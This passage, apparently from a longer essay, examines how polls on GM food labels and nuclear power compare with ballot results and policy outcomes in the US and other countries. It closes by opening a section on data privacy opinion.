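Lusk later asked a national sample of 1,015 people whether they supported or opposed ten food policies. Mandatory GM labels got 82% support, and mandatory labels on "foods containing DNA" got 80%. Nearly all food contains DNA, so the second label would tell shoppers almost nothing. Many people shared the result as proof that the public did not understand the subject.

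McFadden and Lusk (2016), in *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food*, repeated the comparison in a survey of 1,004 people and found 84% support for GM labels and 80% for DNA labels. If everyone answered both questions, at least 64% must have supported both. About a third of respondents thought vegetables had no DNA, and a similar share thought ordinary tomatoes had no genes.

Ignorance of genetics cannot account for the whole result, though. If 32% believed that vegetables had no DNA and 80% wanted DNA labels, then at least 48% wanted the labels without making that mistake. Some of them had probably guessed the right answer, but some must have had another reason. One possible reason is acquiescence, which a long list of policies is likely to encourage. In *DNA labels*, Lusk answers critics who thought he had tricked people. He had put the ten items in random order, and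 61% of the same respondents opposed a tax on sugary drinks, so they were not agreeing to everything. He concedes that the wording was loose. Someone who knows that food contains DNA might have read the item as a question about labelling food in general.

The soda tax result shows that respondents weren't agreeing to everything, but the tax is a poor comparison because it obviously costs money and a label seems free. McFadden and Lusk suggest that people replace a hard question about policy with an easier one, roughly whether they would like "free information about a topic about which you know very little", and nearly everyone would. If so, the GM and DNA majorities have the same source, and both would shrink once people were told the price.

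In the same survey, 58% of respondents said the FDA should decide about GM labels, and only 8% chose a ballot initiative. On a more general question, 35% wanted the decision to rest mainly on the views of average Americans, and the rest preferred experts. Many of the 84% were therefore willing to accept a decision by an agency that had already declined to require labels, though they may not have known this.

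Even so, the majority for GM labels is less empty than the one for DNA labels. Campaigners have gathered nearly a million signatures for a GM label in California alone, while nobody has ever gathered any for a DNA label.

### Proposition 37

The California signatures put Proposition 37 on the ballot for November 2012. It would have required labels on most food made with genetic engineering and sold in shops, and stopped companies from marketing that food as "natural". It exempted restaurant meals, alcohol and meat from animals fed on GM crops. Private citizens could have sued companies that broke the rules.

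For most of the year the measure looked safe. Robert Meadow of Lake Research Partners, which polled for the labelling side, collected the surveys in *The Politics of Genetic Engineering*. The table gives the main ones, along with a late October poll for the University of Southern California (USC) and the *Los Angeles Times* that Lusk (2012) describes in *Prop 37 Appears to Be Losing Support*.

| Date in 2012 | Yes | No | Undecided |
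|---|---|---|---|
| February 17–22 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| August 2 | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| September 13 | 67% | 26% | 7% |
| September 27 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| October 11 | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Late October | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Vote, November 6 | 48.6% | 51.4% | |

Over seven months of polling, the yes share moved by a few points in either direction. Then it fell by 19 points in two weeks, while the no share rose by 18. The number of undecided voters hardly changed, so the net movement was directly from yes to no. The timing suggests that advertising caused the shift. Opponents ran television advertisements for about the last six weeks of the campaign, so they began in the last days of September. Supporters could afford only two weeks. By Meadow's figures, the opposition, mostly seed, pesticide and packaged-food companies, spent $45.6 million, and the supporters spent $8.7 million.

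Opponents could campaign against the measure without persuading Californians that GM food was good for them. According to Meadow, they argued that labels would raise food prices, enforcement would cost money, the measure would set off endless lawsuits, differing state rules would confuse people, and there were too many exemptions, among other things. The last argument is the cleverest because it appeals to people who want labels. A voter who believes in the right to know can be annoyed to learn that the measure covers canned soup but not restaurant meals. According to a Center for Food Safety release, Meadow's firm concluded that this range of arguments let the campaign build a coalition of voters who each found something in the measure to oppose.

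Of all these arguments, the one about prices has the best evidence behind it. Zilberman, Kaplan and colleagues (2013), in *Lessons from the California GM Labeling Proposition*, explain the reversal with a simple model. Let W be the most that a voter would pay each year to have GM food labelled, and C the yearly rise in the food bill that the voter expects labels to cause. Then

the voter votes yes if W > C,

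and the measure passes if the median voter does, meaning the one in the middle when all voters are ranked by W. Suppose that the median voter would pay $60 a year and expects labels to cost $20. The measure passes. If advertisements then persuade people that the cost will be $80, it fails, although everyone values the information exactly as much as before. (The dollar figures are invented.) The model also accounts for the 90% polls, because a question that mentions no price in effect sets C at zero, and anyone who places the slightest value on the information will say yes.

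A campaign can also try to change W by suggesting that GM food carries no risk worth knowing about, but W is an attitude to food that people have had years to form. Hardly any voter has an estimate of what labelling costs, so they have nothing to compare with the first one they hear.

Two surveys from before the vote fit the model reasonably well. McFadden and Lusk (2013), in *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37*, found that voting intentions depended on what people expected labels to cost, and that the opponents' advertisements moved people much more than the supporters' did. Californians said they would accept food bills up to 13.8% higher on average, but a minority willing to pay a great deal can raise an average, and the vote depends on the median. In an earlier USC and *Los Angeles Times* poll, a majority still supported the measure after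 hearing what regulation might cost the state government, according to East County Magazine's *Proposition 37* (2012). That cost was a few hundred thousand dollars from the state budget, which voters would not feel individually as they would higher grocery bills.

People's claims about cost are a weak guide to how they vote on GM labels. In the same July 2013 survey in which respondents picked four labels, 54% said they supported mandatory GM labels "regardless of the cost", though the question gave no amount. Lusk noted that this was inconsistent with California's vote against labelling eight months earlier.

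Jarvis (2013), in *Where Did They Go*, examined the California propositions that the Field Poll covered between 1997 and 2010 and found that support nearly always fell during the campaign. The drop seemed to occur among almost every kind of voter, as one would expect if the campaign caused it. A measure therefore needs a large early lead to survive. Proposition 37 was an extreme example of this decline, and it lost despite an early lead of 40 points.

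It is harder to say how much of the fall in support was due to campaign spending. In *Financing Direct Democracy*, de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2010) found strong effects for spending on both sides in California data from 1976 to 2004. They argue that political scientists had previously seen an effect only from spending against a measure because supporters tend to spend most when their measure is already in trouble, which their study corrects for. If the same was true here, more money for the yes campaign would have helped, and it might have been enough to close a gap of under three points.

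### Three more states

Washington voted on a similar measure, Initiative 522, in November 2013, and it got 48.9%. By Meadow's count, opponents spent $22 million and supporters $8.4 million, and only $550 of the opposition's money came from inside the state. Opponents outspent supporters by a little over two and a half to one, half the ratio in California, but the result was almost identical to California's. As with the gun measures in Maine and Nevada, extra opposition spending did not clearly win more votes.

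In 2014, labelling measures lost in Oregon and Colorado, where opponents heavily outspent supporters. Oregon's measure came within a thousand votes of passing, out of about 1.5 million. Colorado's, whose supporters had very little money for advertising, lost by nearly two to one. Seattle pollster Stuart Elway, who had watched Washington's measure lose, described the 2014 campaigns as a repeat. In an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he said that labels polled well and then support "cratered" in the last month. In his view, people favour labelling without considering it much, and reconsider when an expensive campaign raises doubts.

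Supporters won nearly half the vote in every state but Colorado, the only one of the four where they spent less than $8 million. If poll support had depended entirely on the wording of the question, opponents' five-to-one spending advantage in California should have reduced it more than it did.

### Whether voters rejected the idea

Lusk took the four defeats as evidence that views on GM labels are "somewhat malleable", quick reactions that education and persuasion can change. The drop in California and the Rutgers finding that hardly anyone raised the subject unprompted both support his view. But a voter could reject a ballot measure and still want labels.

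In December 2012, a month after the California vote, Lake Research polled 803 people who had voted on Proposition 37. The Center for Food Safety's political arm paid for it. The poll found that 67% still supported mandatory labels, the same share as before the advertisements started. According to the poll's release, 21% of no voters favoured labels.

The 67% and 21% figures are inconsistent if the 21% is a share of no voters. Yes voters made up only 48.6% of the electorate, so even if all of them supported labels, about 18 of the 67 points had to come from no voters, or more than a third of that group. The figures are consistent if the 21% is a share of all voters, which is how one sentence in the release can be read. In that case, about two in five no voters wanted labels. On either reading, this group was far larger than the margin of defeat, and the measure would have passed if 3% of no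 voters had switched.

So a good part of the majority rejected the measure but still supported the idea of labels. Apart from who paid for it, the poll is weak because it asked about labels as a concept, with no price or exemptions, which is the sort of question that produces 90% support in the first place. People who had been persuaded that labels cost too much could still have answered yes. The release also credits the yes campaign's late advertisements for the measure winning 51% to 49% among people who voted on election day, after losing 46% to 54% among early voters. But early voters may just have been older, and the same poll found that 61% of voters aged 65 and over had voted no.

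National opinion did not shift much either. In May 2016, after all four defeats, 88% of Americans supported mandatory labels and 91% agreed that people had a right to know, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans Support GMO Food Labels* (2016). In the same survey, 58% rated their own understanding of GM organisms as fair or poor. Most respondents lived in states that had never had a campaign, so the survey provides little evidence about the effect of the advertisements, but it does rule out a general loss of support.

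Support for the idea of labels was therefore stable for at least eight years, but support for any particular law was soft. Labelling was also a low priority. People who feel strongly about avoiding GM food can already buy organic, which excludes it, but most don't. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found that even students who thought GM food was dangerous and noticed a label saying a product contained it still chose that product. Choosing food in a study is different from voting, but people who won't change brands to avoid GM ingredients are unlikely to change candidates over the issue.

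### Vermont

Labelling laws came through legislatures instead, beginning in small states. Connecticut and Maine passed laws that would take effect only once enough nearby states had passed their own. Maine required five such states, and Connecticut required a combined population of 20 million. Legislators could thus side with the majority at no cost to local businesses, and the laws never took effect.

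In the spring of 2014, Vermont passed a labelling law that did not depend on other states passing similar laws. It required food companies to print "produced with genetic engineering", or a similar phrase, on their packages from July 1, 2016. Vermont has no statewide ballot initiatives, so no one had a reason to spend millions telling residents what labels would cost. The legislature acted on the kind of majority that California's labelling initiative had in polls before the last week of September 2012.

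Vermont has well under 1% of the country's population, but a national company can't easily keep a separate package for it. Many food companies began to disclose GM ingredients to comply with the state's labelling law, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA releases GMO labeling proposal using bioengineered language instead of genetically modified* (2018). Some shoppers far from Vermont saw the labels too.

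This let researchers test how labels affect opinion. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys in Vermont with national ones, using 7,871 responses from three dates before the labels appeared and two after. Their difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in opinion elsewhere from the change in Vermont over the same period. On a five-point scale, opposition in Vermont fell by about 0.28 relative to the rest of the country. When they allowed for different trends in opinion before the labels appeared, the estimate rose to 0.59, which they describe as a 19% fall in opposition. Opponents of labelling had long warned that a mandatory label would have the opposite effect, because it would look like a safety warning and frighten people.

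The headline number is fragile because much of the measured effect depends on one high reading in 2016. Average opposition in Vermont was 3.74 in March 2014 and 4.01 in March 2016, just before the labels appeared. It fell to 3.47 that November, but by March 2017 it was back at 3.72, almost its 2014 level. National respondents also answered a different question, about concern over health hazards, whereas Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM food. The data are fairly good evidence that the labels caused no panic. That was enough to change the mind of Lusk, who writes in *GMO labels* that he had once firmly expected labels to raise concern.

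The study measured feelings about GM food, so it doesn't show whether people in Vermont lost interest in labels once they had them, as the thermostat account of opinion predicts. The state's labelling requirement was in force for less than a month before Congress replaced the law.

### A national law that industry could live with

In 2016 alone, legislators in 25 states introduced 70 bills on labelling GM food. Companies that had fought every ballot measure now faced the prospect of many different state laws, and a single federal law began to look less bad. Congress acted in July 2016 to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Law List Is Announced* (2018), published by Science 2.0, a website with little sympathy for the labelling campaign.

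The law required disclosure on GM foods nationwide. It also barred states from keeping or passing labelling rules that differed from the federal one, which ended Vermont's rule within weeks of its taking effect. The Ninth Circuit's *Natural Grocers v. Brooke Rollins* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, describes the law's terms. Manufacturers could disclose through words on the package, a symbol or a digital link such as a QR code. Restaurants and very small manufacturers were exempt. The Department of Agriculture, which was to write the detailed rules, had no power to recall a product that lacked the disclosure.

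A political scientist comparing polls with policy would record this as a win for the majority, since about 90% wanted mandatory labels and the government mandated them. But the details were left to the Agricultural Marketing Service, part of the U.S. Department of Agriculture, and most of the people who had wanted labels took no part at that stage. When the agency posted 30 questions about the design of the rule in 2017, it received more than 112,000 responses from consumers, farmers, manufacturers, retailers and foreign governments. It later received about 14,000 comments on the draft rule.

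The final rule, issued in December 2018 and binding from 2022, disappointed the campaigners in three ways. It required the word "bioengineered" instead of "GMO" or "genetically modified", the terms shoppers knew. It exempted foods so refined that tests could not detect the modified DNA, which covers much of the cooking oil and sweetener made from GM crops. And it kept the digital link, although the department's own study had concluded that the link would not give shoppers adequate access to the information under ordinary conditions. The department said Congress had given it no authority to drop the option, and added a text-message service.

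The refined-food exemption mattered most. It left out an estimated 70% to 80% of GM foods, according to *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* (Inklebarger, 2026). The Center for Food Safety says highly processed products such as sodas and cooking oils account for about 70% of GM ingredients. The center was suing over the rule, so it had reason to prefer a high estimate, but a high figure is plausible because corn, soybeans and sugar beets are the main GM crops and most of what reaches shoppers from them is refined.

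The center, a few retailers and some small labelling groups sued in 2020. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the agency had made a legal error by excluding refined foods, and that the rules on digital links and text messages had to be struck down. It upheld the use of the word "bioengineered". On August 3, 2026 the district court gave the department until January 1, 2028 to replace the unlawful parts, which lapse after that date.

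The rules the department writes before the deadline will determine whether four-fifths of products carry a label, the share given in the title of Inklebarger's article. The department planned to propose a new definition of "bioengineered food" in summer 2026 and new rules on digital disclosure in spring 2027, according to Begley and Schultz (2026), in *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. If neither is in force by the deadline, companies that relied on the cancelled provisions will have to change their labels. Until then they can follow the old rule, under which a bottle of soda sweetened with syrup from GM corn usually needs no disclosure.

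## Nuclear power: opinion that moves with wording, accidents and energy prices

Support for labels on GM food stayed near 90% for years, even though voters rejected particular labelling laws. Opinion on nuclear power has been less stable. Since the 1970s, American majorities have favoured it, opposed it and favoured it again, and at most points a pollster could have found a different majority by changing the question. People in several countries have also voted in referendums on whether to build, run or close reactors, so the polls can be compared with actual votes.

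### Fifty years of American polls

Americans leaned in favour of nuclear power in the mid-1970s. A 1976 poll found 48% for building more nuclear plants and 31% against, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a history based on the Roper Center's poll archive. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed more than forty polls taken by January 1980.

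The Harris poll had been asking whether people favoured more plants. Supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. By August their lead had recovered to 19 points. It disappeared for a while in the autumn, when a presidential commission reported on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. Although that was about half the original lead, only about 7 people in 100 had moved from support to opposition.

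One reason for the mild reaction is that opinion had started to turn earlier. In October 1978 Harris found 56% against a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% in favour, and another pollster got nearly the same result just after the Three Mile Island accident. On a similar Gallup question, opposition rose from 45% in June 1976 to 60% in April 1979. Most of that 15-point rise had probably happened by autumn 1978, although Gallup's two figures alone could make the accident seem responsible for all of it.

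The larger fall in support came in the early 1980s, when neither of the two famous accidents was in the news. Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who analysed 26 years of polls, told IEEE Spectrum (*Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*) that much of the fall coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Ann Bisconti, a pollster with long ties to the nuclear industry, argues in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (2021) that the 1979 oil crisis kept support up for three years, and that support fell once energy was off the public agenda and people no longer saw a need for new plants. The two explanations are compatible, and both make the accident itself less important.

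Rosa's statements about Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in April 1986, conflict. He wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, a 2001 article, that the disaster crystallised American opposition, but Spectrum reports him as finding that it had little effect. After the explosion, 62% opposed new plants, the first majority against them according to the Roper Center, and opposition to a plant in people's own area reached 73%. Opposition had been rising for several years, so the disaster may have consolidated a trend more than it started one. Even then, people who opposed new plants split almost evenly, 47% to 45%, on whether to keep existing ones running.

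Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports support for using nuclear energy for electricity since 1994, when 57% were in favour. Opinion was evenly divided in 2001, and support peaked at 62% in 2010. It fell to 44% in 2016, the only year in which a majority was opposed, and was back at 61% in March 2025. It is unclear how much of the decline after 2010 was caused by the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Two weeks after they began, most Americans still told Gallup that nuclear plants were safe, and support took five years to reach its low.

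Gallup (2019) attributed the swings to energy prices instead, because oil was expensive in 2010 and cheap in 2016. Prices explain the recent rise less well. In 2022, when petrol prices were rising sharply, 47% of Americans worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy, yet opinion on nuclear power was divided. By 2025 only 35% worried that much, and support had gone up. Something else must have helped, most likely that large technology companies promised to buy nuclear power for their data centres and that leaders of both parties agreed the country needs more of it.

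The newest polls all show rising support for nuclear power. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) put support for more plants at 59%, up from 43% five years earlier. Gallup (2026) found that 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019. Bisconti's *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2026) reports the highest figure, 77% in favour, which equals the record in a series that began in 1983.

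Republicans support nuclear power more than Democrats do, by 69% to 52% in Pew's survey. Gallup's 2025 figures were 74% for Republicans, 64% for independents and 46% for Democrats. The gap is modest by American standards. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) shows that, when people were asked whether to put more emphasis on each of six energy sources, the parties were closest on nuclear power, at 10 points apart. In Pew's survey, men and women differed more than the parties did, with 74% of men and 44% of women wanting more plants.

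### What the question asks

After Three Mile Island, pollsters asked twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety. Opposition varied by 40 points depending on how reassuring the wording was, according to the Resources for the Future review. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions had been answered, but only 21% to 26% would have objected if the government had licensed more plants while insisting on better safety standards. Many people must have held both views, which are consistent if they supported new plants on condition that they were safe. The first question implied that safety was still in doubt, and the second implied that it would be improved.

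Support for nuclear power also varied with question wording in 1999, when no accident was in the news. Rosa reports that 26% favoured building more nuclear plants in a national poll that March. Another question that month described nuclear power as a way of dealing with the pollution that causes climate change. Support was 16 points higher, at 42%, but most people were still opposed. An Associated Press poll that year asked about the use of nuclear energy and found 45% in favour, with a quarter saying they did not know, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*.

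Support for nuclear power varies almost as widely across recent poll questions. *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025), by the climate campaign group ecoAmerica, includes one of the most favorable questions.

| Question | Poll | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Use nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity" | Bisconti, May 2026 | 77% |
| Convert retired coal plants to nuclear, if that gave "cleaner and more reliable energy" | ecoAmerica, 2025 | 73% |
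| Add a small reactor beside the nearest existing nuclear plant | Bisconti, May 2026 | 70% |
| Use nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity | Gallup, March 2025 | 61% |
| Build more nuclear plants | Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | 59% |
| Put more emphasis on nuclear power | Gallup, March 2026 | 46% |
| Build a nuclear plant in your area | Gallup, March 2026 | 45% |

The phrase "one of the ways" is easy to accept because it doesn't commit respondents to a new plant or to giving up anything else. But wording can't explain the gap between Bisconti and Gallup, because they ask nearly the same question. In 2025 Bisconti found 28% opposed, and so about 72% in favour, compared with Gallup's 61%. Bisconti surveys an online panel and reports no "don't know" share, while Gallup interviews a random sample by telephone. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, complains that industry polls also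 list the benefits of nuclear power before asking for an opinion. That objection doesn't apply to the headline figure in Bisconti's 2026 survey, because she asked that question before presenting her favourable statements.

Gallup found that 53% of people opposed a nuclear plant in their area in 2026, down from 63% in 2001, while seven in ten opposed an AI data centre near them. Of the people who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, 71% would accept a plant in their area. Bisconti thinks the words "your area" raise opposition because city dwellers picture a reactor in the middle of town, and that naming an existing nuclear site solves this. In her poll, 70% approved of a small reactor at such a site, which gives her view some support. But only 24% of the same respondents had heard of small modular reactors, the new type she was asking about, so many were approving something they had just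 learned existed.

She has also tested how much information changes people's opinions. In 2025 her respondents said whether they favoured nuclear energy and then guessed which of four sources was the most reliable clean one. Only 30% picked nuclear. They then saw a graph showing what share of its maximum output each kind of plant produces, with nuclear first, and answered the original question again. The share strongly in favour rose from 29% to 44%, and opposition fell from 28% to 15%. In 2026 she tried eight favourable statements instead, and strong support rose only from 30% to 33%. Neither test had a control group, and people who have just been shown the right answer may want to seem to have learned it. Respondents also saw no unfavourable information, such as a graph of construction costs. Still, if one graph can nearly halve opposition, much of that opposition was weakly held, and by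 Bisconti's figures about 65% of Americans only "somewhat" favour or oppose nuclear energy.

A comparison with wind and solar power suggests that party cues affect opinion on energy. In 2020, 65% of Republicans said the country should give renewable energy priority over fossil fuels. By March 2026 only 28% did, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), after a Republican administration had cut subsidies for renewables. Neither party's leaders tell their voters to oppose nuclear power, and support for it rose by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2020 and 2025. Opinion on nuclear power could therefore split quickly if one party turned against it, though this comparison isn't an experiment, and prices and technology changed over the same years.

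### The 1976 initiatives

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, the first of seven state initiatives that year to restrict nuclear power. It would have required existing plants to cut their output in stages unless Congress lifted the $560 million limit on what the industry would pay after an accident and two-thirds of the state legislature confirmed that reactors and waste storage were safe. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976) calculated that nuclear power in the state could have ended by June 1987.

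Supporters of California's Proposition 15 in 1976 called it a safety measure, and opponents called it a nuclear shutdown. It got 32.5% of the vote. According to Ballotpedia's *1976 ballot measures*, similar measures that November got 29% in Colorado, 30% in Arizona, 32% in Ohio, 33% in Washington and 42% in Oregon. Montana's also failed.

Deborah and Carl Hensler of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, interviewed more than 1,000 Californian adults in a two-stage panel around the vote. RAND's final report, *Evaluating nuclear power*, found that two-thirds of the public supported further nuclear development through 1978 and had voted accordingly. General opinion predicted this ballot result almost to the point, which the polls on GM labels never did, probably because it favoured the status quo. People who already had reactors and thought well of them needed no persuading to vote no,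 and the industry had $7 million to campaign with, against $1 million for the other side. Judging by the answers from 1979, a poll on whether nuclear plants should meet stricter safety conditions would have predicted the vote much less accurately.

Most of the people they interviewed knew very little about nuclear plants. *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), a summary of the same study, reports that knowledge had almost nothing to do with which side people took. Opponents held a consistent set of beliefs about risk, and the best predictor of a person's side was whether they thought radioactive waste would harm future generations. Ignorance of a technology is therefore poor evidence that someone has no real opinion about it.

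Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility that ran much of the no campaign, reached a similar conclusion in *California's Proposition 15*. It attributed the defeat to voters seeing the measure as too drastic, after a campaign about higher bills and lost jobs. Voters also had a milder option, because a week before the election the legislature had passed three laws that blocked new plants until, among other things, the federal government had identified a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. The laws applied only to plants that did not exist, so nobody lost a job or a cheaper bill because of them in 1976. The federal government still has not identified such a method, and the laws have kept new reactors out of California ever since. The Independent Institute was still campaigning against them in April 2026, in *Ensuring Power Reliability in California*. The state now has one of the longest-lived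 restrictions on nuclear power in the country, although its voters refused by two to one to impose one in 1976.

### Maine Yankee and Rancho Seco

Maine voted three times on whether to close Maine Yankee, its only nuclear plant, which supplied about a third of the state's electricity. The first vote was in September 1980, eighteen months after the Three Mile Island accident. The Christian Science Monitor's *Maine voters swarm polls on A-plant closure issue* (1980) reported that the pro-nuclear side had a very large lead in two polls the previous week. That side won by 59% to 41%. Voters kept the plant open again in 1982, by 56% to 44%, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

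In the third vote, in November 1987, 59% voted to keep the plant running, the same share as in 1980, even though conditions seemed worse for the plant than in either earlier vote. Chernobyl had happened the year before, and Mainers were furious that the federal government might put a permanent nuclear waste dump in their state. *Federal Nuclear Policy and the 1987 Maine Nuclear Referendum* traces the initiative largely to that anger. Voters were willing to restrict the industry, and in 1985 they had approved a measure requiring a statewide vote before anyone could dump low-level waste in Maine. But that measure restricted future dumping, while the 1987 initiative would have closed a plant that was already running.

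Maine Yankee closed anyway in 1996, the historian Howard Segal recounts, after federal inspectors found safety problems and the owners decided that repairs would cost more than the plant was worth. State law still requires a statewide vote before anyone builds another nuclear plant.

Sacramento's voters did close a reactor, Rancho Seco, in June 1989. About 53% voted against letting the city's public utility keep running it, and the utility shut it down at once. Chernobyl may have changed some minds since Californians rejected Proposition 15, but Maine's result suggests that it did not change enough to close a reactor. The bigger difference was the plant's record. Concern about cost had protected reactors elsewhere, but Rancho Seco had been out of action for more than two years after a malfunction in 1985, and the customers, who owned the utility, had seen their bills rise.

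### Votes in other countries

| Vote | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | 50.5% against opening a finished plant | The plant never ran, and the ban still stands |
| Italy, November 1987 | Large majorities for three measures against nuclear power | The last reactors closed in 1990 |
| Italy, June 2011 | About 94% against new plants | The government approved a bill to allow them in 2025 |
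| Switzerland, November 2016 | 54% against closing reactors early | Reactors may run as long as they are safe |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | 58% for an energy law that bans new plants | The government proposed lifting the ban in 2025 |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | 74% for reopening a closed plant | The vote failed because turnout was too low |

No poll could have predicted the Austrian result, since fewer than 31,000 votes out of 3.2 million separated the two sides. Bruno Kreisky, the chancellor, had asked for the referendum because he expected to win it. He then hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave opposition voters who did not object to the reactor a reason to vote against it. Part of the 50.5% vote against the reactor therefore reflected opinion of Kreisky. Voters re-elected him with a bigger majority six months later.

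In October 2016, polls showed about 57% of Swiss voters supporting a Green party proposal to close every reactor after 45 years. By mid-November the sides were nearly level, and the proposal got only 46% of the vote. Opponents had campaigned on warnings about imported coal power and compensation claims from the plants' owners, and support eroded much as it had for GM labels. The 2017 law, which banned new reactors but left existing ones alone, had the government's support. It led in the polls from the start and lost only a few points before passing. Within six months, the Swiss had refused to close existing reactors and agreed not to build new ones, a distinction that voters in California and Maine had also made.

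A poll could have correctly predicted which side would get more votes in Taiwan's reactor referendum and still been wrong about the outcome. The reactor's supporters won by almost three to one, but the law requires yes votes from a quarter of all registered voters, about 5 million, and they had 4.3 million. Turnout was under 30%. This is a nearly pure case of low-priority opinion, although the rule also distorts the figures, because opponents gain by staying at home. Similarly, 89% of voters in Lithuania's 2008 referendum chose to keep the country's old Soviet-built plant open, but turnout fell just short of the required 50%. Italy's 2011 referendum, held three months after Fukushima, met the same kind of threshold with turnout of about 55%.

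### What decided policy between the votes

American utilities stopped ordering reactors before the public turned against them. Rosa dates the last order to 1978, when Harris still found two supporters for every opponent. Costs were rising, and electricity demand was growing more slowly than the utilities had forecast. In *Nuclear Power* (1983), Cohen and Lichter blamed activists and the mass media for the lack of orders since Three Mile Island. Both may have helped keep orders from resuming, but they can't explain why orders had stopped before the accident.

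American nuclear plants that companies had started earlier kept opening despite public opposition to new ones. Of the 94 reactors running in 2025, 44 began operating in the 1980s, and the national total peaked at 111 in 1990, a few years after a majority had come to oppose new plants. More recently, support rose by 16 points between 2020 and 2025, but over the past decade eight reactors shut and only three opened. A reactor takes so long to plan and build that it reflects the economics of ten or fifteen years earlier, and a government can't easily speed it up to satisfy a majority.

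Organised local opposition could stop a plant even where national opinion could not. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required a workable evacuation plan around every reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that the area around the new Shoreham plant could not be evacuated safely, and refused to take part in a plan. The utility finished the plant for more than $5 billion, but it never went into commercial service. In Switzerland, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, in 1975, and parliament abandoned the project in 1988. In both places a few thousand committed opponents acted at a stage where they could block the project.

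Germany shows how a party can turn opposition to nuclear power into policy. Its Green party grew out of the anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s, entered the national parliament in 1983 and joined the government in 1998. In 2002 that government passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within months of Fukushima. Two weeks after the accident began, the Greens had won the premiership of Baden-Württemberg, a state that conservatives had governed for nearly 58 years. The result gave Merkel evidence that the issue was changing votes, which a poll majority rarely provides. A later government closed the last three reactors in April 2023, even though 59% of Germans thought this was the wrong decision, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD.

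### Whether a disaster makes policy last

In Austria, Germany and Italy, a nuclear accident saved an existing policy against nuclear power, and a party or movement was ready to make use of the accident. Austria's ban, the oldest of the three, followed a vote held almost five months before Three Mile Island, so it was not a response to an accident. Supporters of the country's unused plant spent years trying to get it opened, until Chernobyl ended their efforts. Germany and Italy seem to fit the expectation that accidents turn vague concern into permanent rules, since both gave up nuclear power after accidents and neither has a working reactor today. But Fukushima happened just as their governments were undoing earlier decisions against nuclear power.

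Policies produced by accidents alone have been less durable. Sweden held a referendum in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, in which all three options led to a phase-out, and parliament set 2010 as the end date. In 2010, parliament voted to allow replacement reactors instead. Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to new plants in 1990, after Chernobyl, but declined to extend it in 2003. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, postponed the closures several times and repealed the law in 2025.

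Japan, where the worst recent accident took place, is the hardest case for the idea. After Fukushima, the country shut down all its reactors, which had supplied about a third of its electricity. For roughly a decade, most Japanese told pollsters they opposed restarting them. In the same years the Liberal Democratic Party, which wanted the restarts, won four general elections in a row. Voters who held a stable view on nuclear power evidently chose their government for other reasons. A stricter regulator, court orders and local governments whose consent the utilities needed slowed the restarts. Nuclear power had recovered to 9% of the country's electricity in 2025, and the government wants more.

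Most of the policies that survived applied to reactors that had already closed or had never run. A closed plant has no workforce to defend it and no cheap power to lose, whereas the owners of Swedish and Belgian reactors with closing dates twenty years away had all that time to argue for extensions. Bans on future plants meet little opposition until somebody wants to build one, and are then easy to repeal. In 1978, two years after rejecting a similar proposal, Montana's voters gave themselves the right to approve or reject any nuclear plant in the state. The legislature repealed that law in 2021 without a public vote.

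## Data privacy: steady concern, weak behaviour, and laws won by a few people

Opinion on data privacy has been much steadier than opinion on nuclear power. In May 2023, 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies use the data they collect, and 72% wanted more government regulation of what companies can do with it, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023). Another 18% wanted about the same amount and 7% wanted less. Among Democrats, 78% wanted more regulation, as did 68% of Republicans. Pew surveyed 5,101 adults, and a similar survey in 2019 had much the same result.

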